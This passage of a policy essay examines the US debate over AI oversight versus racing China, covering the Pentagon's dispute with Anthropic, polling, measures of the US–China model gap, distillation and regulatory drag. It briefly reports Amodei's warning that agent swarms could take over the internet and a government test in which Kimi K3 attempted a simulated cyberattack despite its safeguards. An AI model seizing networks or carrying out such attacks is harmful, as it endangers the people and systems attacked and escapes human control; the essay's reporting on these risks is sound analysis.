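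Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to letting a company decide, arguing that elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for military operations, while Amodei answers to his board. They added that no commander wants to discover during a battle that a supplier disapproves. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic said it could not do either once the model was running on the military's own systems.

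On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. That night OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said banned mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI agreed that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, and tied its limits to existing law and policy. The Pentagon would apparently accept limits on those terms, but would not let a company claim the right to set stricter limits than the law does.

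The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Instead, it relied on two procurement laws meant to keep enemies from sabotaging military systems. In March, Anthropic sued under both laws in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order and one of the designations on March 26. She wrote that the military was free to stop buying Claude, but that the government had gone much further and appeared to be punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the danger of interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". The United States had gone to war with Iran on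 February 28. Both rulings were preliminary and applied only while the cases continued.

Judge Lin found it easier to rule against the government because she did not have to decide how dangerous Claude's limits were. The Supreme Court was in a similar position in the 1952 steel case. The government's claim of urgency was also weak, because it would not keep using Claude for another six months if it really feared sabotage. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in its first strikes on Iran, hours after Trump's order.

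The Pentagon is right that one executive's conscience is a poor substitute for law. A different executive might have sold the same model with no limits, and voters could not have removed either one. But this is a reason for Congress to write the limits rather than to have none.

### Emergencies on the other side

Supporters of oversight also say that survival is at stake. Newsweek reported that in a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban. A senator cannot legally declare an emergency, and Sanders was asking colleagues to vote on a bill, so he was not trying to avoid debate. But banning a whole class of technology is drastic, so supporters of a ban need to show how likely the disaster is, just as Johnson needs to show how likely a pause is to give China the lead.

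Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned on November 30 that AI could be near a tipping point, after which it would improve itself without human direction, though he gave no date for this. He asked governments to agree that people must always stay in control of AI, and planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks. He also indicated that a British AI law should wait for the international principles, although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. If the tipping point is as near as he fears, waiting could be dangerous, and Britain could have required its own companies to accept checks in the meantime.

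Amodei took more of a risk than either of them by giving a timeframe. He said that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He was expressing a worry about what such a swarm could do, and he gave no probability. If no swarm attacks by then, his supporters may say that pacing worked, and his critics will say that he raised a false alarm.

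## Whom does the argument persuade?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most also tell pollsters they would risk that lead to get stricter rules. They seem to accept the survival argument's premise that the rivalry matters but reject its conclusion that oversight must give way.

### Polls on rules and the lead

In an April 2026 survey by the polling company Change Research, a majority of registered voters chose stricter AI rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down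 China's AI.

The word "potentially" makes the downside sound small, and voters might answer differently if they thought China would certainly take the lead. Some may also believe that the United States is not ahead now. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI, 12 percent think the United States is, and a third are not sure.

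Pew Research Center asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat, and 22 percent said not too or not at all. Republicans considered this more important than Democrats did, and people aged 65 or older were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call it extremely or very important.

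RAND had asked a similar question a year earlier, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent gave at least a 6, including 37 percent who gave a 10. Pew's result is similar, at 77 percent, when its "somewhat" group is included. But an opponent of regulation could quote RAND to show that nearly three-quarters of Americans care about leading, while a supporter could quote Pew to show that fewer than half care very much. RAND concluded that Americans think winning the race "should be a top national priority", but it had not asked what they would give up to win.

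Groups that want rules can also choose poll questions that get the results they want. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors more caution, asked voters how the United States should use its lead in AI. TIME reported that 50 percent wanted to use it to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while only 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the cautious option applied to every country, so people could choose it without accepting any risk of losing to China.

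In a poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for a ban depended on the alternative. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63 percent chose an outright ban. But only 21 percent wanted to ban more powerful AI when they could choose mandatory safety standards instead. A campaigner could use the poll to claim either that most Americans want a ban or that few do. The least popular proposal was preemption of state AI laws, which 16 percent supported.

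In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists. More respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. However, respondents could agree with all of these statements, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they had to.

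Among the polls in this table, only Change Research's asked people to accept a possible loss in exchange for rules.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What supporters of rules had to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, on the AI Policy Institute's poll | June 2024 | Voters | Nothing, since the rules would hold back China too |
| Change Research | March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | American companies' competitiveness |
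| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Not asked |
| Change Research | April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Possibly the lead over China |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Only the other policy in each pair |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Not asked |

### Experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random. If thousands of people choose between pairs of imaginary apartments, for example, a researcher can work out how much a lower rent or a better location raises the chance that someone picks an apartment. People don't have to explain what they value, which they may not know.

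In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method to study AI rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals covering AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

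People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43 percent of the pairs. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57 percent gives a gap of about 21 points, so people chose safety roughly 60 percent of the time when the goals differed.

Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, but their preference for safety here was too weak to rule out chance. None of the proposals mentioned a race with China, and someone who would accept slower innovation might not accept a Chinese lead.

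In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) tested messages about the race. They told everyone in their survey that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some people then read a short news article. One version quoted a National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Two others, one quoting Elon Musk and one quoting Stephen Hawking, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.

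Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if that made the arms race worse. They also said how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05).

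In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the appeal to stay ahead did little to change people's minds. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The experiment may have underestimated the effect of the race message, because even the people who read no article had just heard that a race was beginning.

Few researchers seem to have tested whether people are persuaded by the argument politicians now make, that a particular rule would let China win. One test would be to describe the same rule to two random groups and tell only one that America might lose its lead because of it. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which about half the participants imagined being president and hearing of a Chinese AI breakthrough. But there were only 42 participants, all from one online channel, which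 is far too few to settle the question.

Larger studies on related subjects suggest that messages can change opinions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that telling Americans about AI's environmental benefits lowered their support for regulating it. A well-made message about China might do the same. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China and found evidence that people in a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation with its rival. If that applies to AI, warnings that China is catching up could make Americans less willing to agree to joint safety rules with China.

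### Why officials may respond more strongly

American officials do not always accept the survival argument. The Senate, for example, voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. Still, officials use the argument much more than one would expect from the polls. Social position may partly explain this. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Few of these people were officials, but most senior officials fit the description.

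Kaufmann, whose signs of threat inflation came from the debate over invading Iraq, also tried to explain why the inflated claims persuaded people. Many scholars expect open debate in a democracy to expose bad arguments for war, since voters will suffer the consequences of a war. Kaufmann thought debate failed to do this in 2002 partly because only the White House had access to all the intelligence and could choose what to release.

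Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration published part of the intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003, after the invasion. The administration also quoted Hussein Kamel, a former head of Iraq's weapons programs, on how Iraq had lied to inspectors, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and none questioned the administration's claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions or his supposed nuclear program.

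Kaufmann listed four other causes: the president's authority on security, the weakness of the press and the opposition, the fear that followed the September 11 attacks, and a change in the question being debated. Before 2002, officials had mostly asked whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbors, and most experts thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam would attack Americans. For this last cause, Kaufmann drew on Kenneth Arrow and William Riker, who studied how a faction that keeps losing on one issue can win by making another issue more important, if the new issue divides the majority.

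The same thing could happen with AI. Most voters want rules, but opponents may win over some of those who also want a lead over China if they can make the debate about China. The polls suggest this has not yet worked on most of the public.

Kaufmann's account has several weaknesses. He admitted that nobody can predict the future from one case, though he thought all the causes except the shock of September 11 were permanent features of American politics. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann debated a competing explanation of the same events. A later book by Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus challenged the usual story of a passive press and public. Brechlin welcomed the book in *Book Review* but did not find its arguments groundbreaking.

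The missile gap also fits Kaufmann's argument poorly, because many Americans believed in it even though the best intelligence, which Eisenhower controlled, was reassuring. The government has less control over the evidence about AI, because anyone can test a Chinese model that is open to the public. But outsiders can't see secret projects or most spying, so officials can still say they know something alarming that they can't share.

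Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argued in *Hawkish Biases* that almost all the biases psychologists had recently discovered favor hawkish decisions, meaning suspicious or aggressive ones. They said that if a hawk and a dove advise a president, these biases will make the hawk's arguments "more persuasive than they deserve to be".

One of these biases is the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They tended to assume that the writers meant what they wrote, even after learning that the writers had been assigned a side. People also tend to trust a proposal less when it comes from a rival. An official with both biases might take a Chinese subsidy for AI as proof of hostile aims, then dismiss a Chinese offer of talks as a trick.

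Kahneman and Renshon also list overconfidence, but it fits the survival argument less well. It could lead a country into a race it expects to win, but officials who felt sure of winning would have little reason to give up oversight.

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and that their evidence came mostly from experiments that did not involve conflict. They also gave a counterexample from the 1930s, when more politicians should have blamed Hitler's actions on his character. Voters have the same biases, so psychology alone cannot explain why officials would respond more strongly. Officials do hear more security advice, and discussing it in a group may not reduce their biases much. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were about as prone to such biases as individuals.

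A study published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, attributes threat inflation to the groups that gain from it. A few companies and agencies gain a lot from policies against a threat, while millions of taxpayers each pay a little, so the companies and agencies work harder to persuade officials. This explanation fits defense contractors and AI companies that want fewer rules. But some AI companies and artists want more rules, so officials hear from organized interests on both sides.

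### The November 2026 elections

The AI industry also tried to influence who was elected. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.) The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman was another large donor. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

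Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In those races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data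 Center Darline".

Public First had mixed results too. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the state's AI law. But it spent $960,000 on a Republican in an Alabama primary who went on to lose in November.

A network's success rate is a poor measure of its influence because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that the PAC's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

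The elections were also a poor test of the survival argument, because voters seldom heard it from these groups. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) reported that both networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. Democrats won control of both chambers, so some of the Republicans backed by AI money would probably have lost even without it. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger over data centers with helping Democrats. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people who worry about their electricity bills may be happy for the country to build them elsewhere.

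Leading the Future may have avoided AI in its advertisements because it doubted that its case would win votes. But Public First avoided the subject too, even though most people in the polls wanted stricter rules. Both networks may have thought that voters cared more about other issues.

Political money can also influence officials without changing an election result. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, whatever voters think of it.

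## Is China racing, and how large is the American lead?

More than a third of Americans think China is ahead in AI. Most tests show the United States ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on who is measuring. In 2026, researchers put the lead at 2.7 percent, about eight months, and seven times as much computing power.

The survival argument assumes that China is racing to build the most capable AI and that a Chinese win would be irreversible. Measuring the American lead can't show whether either assumption is true, because a country can be close behind without racing, and one that loses the lead may regain it.

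### Measuring the lead

The smallest estimate of the American lead comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Models gain or lose points from these votes, much as chess players do from games. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reported that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

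A percentage is a poor way to describe this gap, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change which models people prefer, but it would shrink the gap from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent. The difference in points, d, is more informative. On a chess-style scale, the leader should win this share of the votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a 39-point lead, the American model should win about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), so the best American model should have won at least 85 percent of the time. Chinese chatbots have clearly become much better at pleasing users. But Stanford HAI warns that companies may have adapted their models to the site, which would make their scores a worse guide to general ability.

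*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent in October. Each called its figure a record low, although Stanford's March figure was lower than both. The three percentages come from different tests, so they are not comparable.

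Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap in months. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, then works out how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI has since found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the national gap has probably narrowed too.

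The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only two months behind.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent because it leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone may account for a third of China's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as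 lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the country's computers.

| Publisher | What it compared | Data up to | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Users' votes on answers | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Epoch AI | Combined benchmark scores | December 2025 | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | April 2026 | About 8 months |
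| Epoch AI | Location of AI computing power since 2022 | Autumn 2026 | 72 percent to about 10 percent |

The figures differ partly because some tests are too easy. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46 and 79. An evaluator who uses mostly easy tests, or public tests that developers have practiced on, will find a small gap.

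CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, so its results deserve some suspicion. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to reassure Americans would probably have left that out.

A lead measured in months can also mean two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking. Someone deciding how long the United States could pause without losing its lead needs the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast. The two are equal only if China takes as long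 to make the same progress as the United States did.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Like Sputnik, R1 was a real achievement from which Americans concluded too much.

DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model on Arena. On Epoch AI's combined scale, it scored 139, between OpenAI's smaller o1-mini (137), released in September 2024, and o1 (143), released a month before R1. That puts R1 one to four months behind. Alibaba's Qwen3 had passed o1 by July 2025, seven months after o1 came out, but OpenAI had released the stronger o3 in April. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later that year, it found them behind American ones in performance, security and even cost.

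Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, caused a bigger stir on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put the gap at "zero months". But Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*.

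Later tests supported Moonshot's assessment. The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest mathematics problems in Epoch AI's tests, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

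scaling01 showed how much the choice of index matters. K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index that gives most weight to coding and office tasks, but about five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's score. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months and thought four was the minimum. China had therefore narrowed the gap, but had not closed it. American companies have also released stronger models since July.

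K3 was still good enough to be dangerous. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and anyone can now download it. An American model would have broken in more often, but that makes little difference to a hospital with poor security.

### What China wants

The Chinese government's AI+ plan, published in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI and sets no target for building AGI. It covers factories, health care, schools and government offices, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

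The Communist Party took a similar line in its recommendations for the current Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They urge the country to take the lead in applying AI to industry and call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, including chips and basic software, but not AI models. However, Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), saw signs in the plan that China was moving toward a bigger push for AGI. Translation adds to the uncertainty. In 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to take *tongyong* AI seriously, and *tongyong* AI can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

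Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says his goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each invested more than that in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing that year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

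Tang Jie of the Chinese AI company Zhipu said China's gap with the United States may be "actually widening". Other Chinese technology leaders also lowered expectations in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Chinese executives who want more chips or government support have a reason to say they are behind, just as American executives who want fewer rules have a reason to say China is about to overtake them.

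Beijing has sometimes put other aims ahead of speed. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington had just allowed them to import. The regulators cited security, but they also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. This fits a government preparing for a long contest better than one in a short race to AGI, which would probably have taken every chip it could get.

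China also keeps adding AI rules beyond the security assessments it already required. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and that December regulators proposed rules for companion chatbots. A voluntary national safety framework covers the danger of people losing control of AI. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when the British and American testers told it to.

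This evidence may mean that Beijing wants diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained the most power from general technologies such as electricity by using them widely, whether or not they invented them. If Chinese leaders agree, they could accept staying a few months behind the best American models while using AI in more factories. China would still be competing with the United States, but for a different goal from the one American politicians describe.

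The opposing view is that China would race if its leaders saw a decisive advantage within reach. The Soviet Union had only a small atomic program until August 1945. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. Chinese leaders could react the same way to a startling American model, and they could order companies to pool their chips more easily than an American president could. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, alarmed some people in China. One cybersecurity analyst there wrote that his country was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

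The diffusion view fits China's plans and spending better. The second view is a prediction about what Chinese leaders would do in circumstances they haven't faced, so today's plans cannot refute it. Signs that they had changed their minds would include the government pooling several companies' computers or stopping companies from giving away their best models. Even then, China would start with about a seventh of America's computing power.

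### How leads shrink and how they might last

AI companies lose part of their lead whenever they publish. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and described it in a 2017 paper. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Ideas also flow from China to America. Arbel and Tokson report that Meta assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

Companies also copy models by distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with less than half as many parameters as R1 uses at one time, scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97. But on harder science questions it scored 59 percent, compared with 71.5 for R1.

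Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make a company's computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times further, which is about what many Chinese companies would need to catch up. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so uneven. American companies can limit distillation by keeping their best models private, but then they lose customers.

Theft could close the gap faster than either method. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copied them would immediately have the product of billions of dollars of research. China would still need chips to run the stolen model for millions of users, and chips are much harder to copy.

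The best case for a lasting American lead rests on hardware. Arbel and Tokson generally expect leads to erode, but they acknowledge that the West has kept its lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and practical skill, which nobody can download. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent.

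Washington could give up this advantage by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial stake in those measures, and there is some reason to doubt its estimate. The United States already had an enormous advantage in chips in 2025, yet Chinese models were only about seven months behind. Anthropic blames loopholes for the small gap. If it is right, closing them should widen the gap, but the gap has recently been shrinking.

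AI that speeds up AI research could make leads last longer. METR, an organization that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these estimates.

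METR also measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 it put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At the earlier pace, a country with a six-month lead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival could, compared with 3.2 times as long at the newer pace. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

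METR did not compare American companies with Chinese ones, so its findings do not show that the lead is growing. If American research ran at double speed for a year while Chinese research did not speed up, the lead would grow by a year's worth of Chinese work. But Chinese researchers have AI assistants too, and according to scaling01, K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. If China gets each improvement in research tools six months after the United States does, both countries could speed up while the lead stays at six months.

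### Could a lead become decisive?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to use them to stop the Soviet program. AI might be different, because a government could copy a new model onto thousands of computers in a day. Anthropic argues that China could deploy a new military capability within weeks. But a cyberattack would not remove an opponent's nuclear weapons, and Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's are not connected to networks.

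A short lead can be valuable without being decisive. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, and in one month Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese spies could have used those flaws before anyone fixed them. That is a serious reason to want to stay ahead, but much weaker evidence that a country that fell behind for six months would never recover.

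Even Anthropic, which wants a large American lead, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the survival argument's claim that defeat would be permanent, unless AI starts improving itself so quickly that a follower can no longer benefit from copying. METR's findings make that possibility more worrying than it was a year ago, but nobody has yet observed it.

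### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China's actions did not support American leaders' claim that the two countries were racing for dominance through AGI, and that by acting on this belief, American leaders could start such a race. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could discourage caution and cooperation even if nobody was racing.

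The belief that China is racing could come true through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each government may want only to protect itself but both end up less safe. The United States builds data centers and restricts chip sales because it fears China. Chinese leaders take this as preparation to dominate them and put more money into AI. Americans then point to the new spending as proof that they were right.

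In September 2026 the Chinese website Huxiu published *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*, a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States and urged the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. An introduction to the translation told Chinese readers that the "security threats" in the report were a way to lobby for suppressing China. But the introduction did not call for a crash program, and one article cannot show that American warnings about Chinese AI change policy in Beijing.

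The usual reply is that the rivalry came first. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan the next year, long before the American chip controls of 2022. The two governments were arguing over Taiwan before either had an AI policy. Chinese officials also recognized the importance of AI without needing to hear it from American speeches. China's 2017 AI plan came two months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

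This reply explains why the two countries compete, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about the kind of competition. Governments can compete for decades over chips and factories without deciding that safety tests take too long. Chip controls have probably influenced Beijing more than speeches have, and even Americans who support the controls for good reasons should expect Beijing to respond. Nine years after Sam Altman warned of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project, there is no public evidence of one, though China now has far more of the engineers and companies it would need to start one.

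## How much of a lead would oversight cost?

California's and New York's reporting laws would probably shorten the United States' lead over China by a few days. A slow licensing system could eliminate most of the lead, and a long enough pause would eliminate all of it. These estimates are rough because most writing on regulatory drag (the time or capability developers lose to oversight) relies on forecasts or on experience from other industries.

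### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the "Regulation Sacrifice" makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A burst of speed produces a durable lead.
2. Oversight slows developers enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri calls the second one the "Low Drag Assumption", a confusing name for the belief that drag is heavy. He rejects all three.

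His main evidence against a durable lead is how quickly Chinese models have caught up, which is weak evidence about AI that improves itself. It also complicates his argument, because if leads last only months, losing one is less of a disaster, but a delay of a few months is enough to lose it.

Most of his evidence on how much oversight slows development comes from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where companies try out new products under supervision, and it cut the average wait for authorization by 40 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress reformed the process in 1992; more recently, the median was about 9.9 months. California's rule that carmakers must sell zero-emission vehicles helped Tesla grow.

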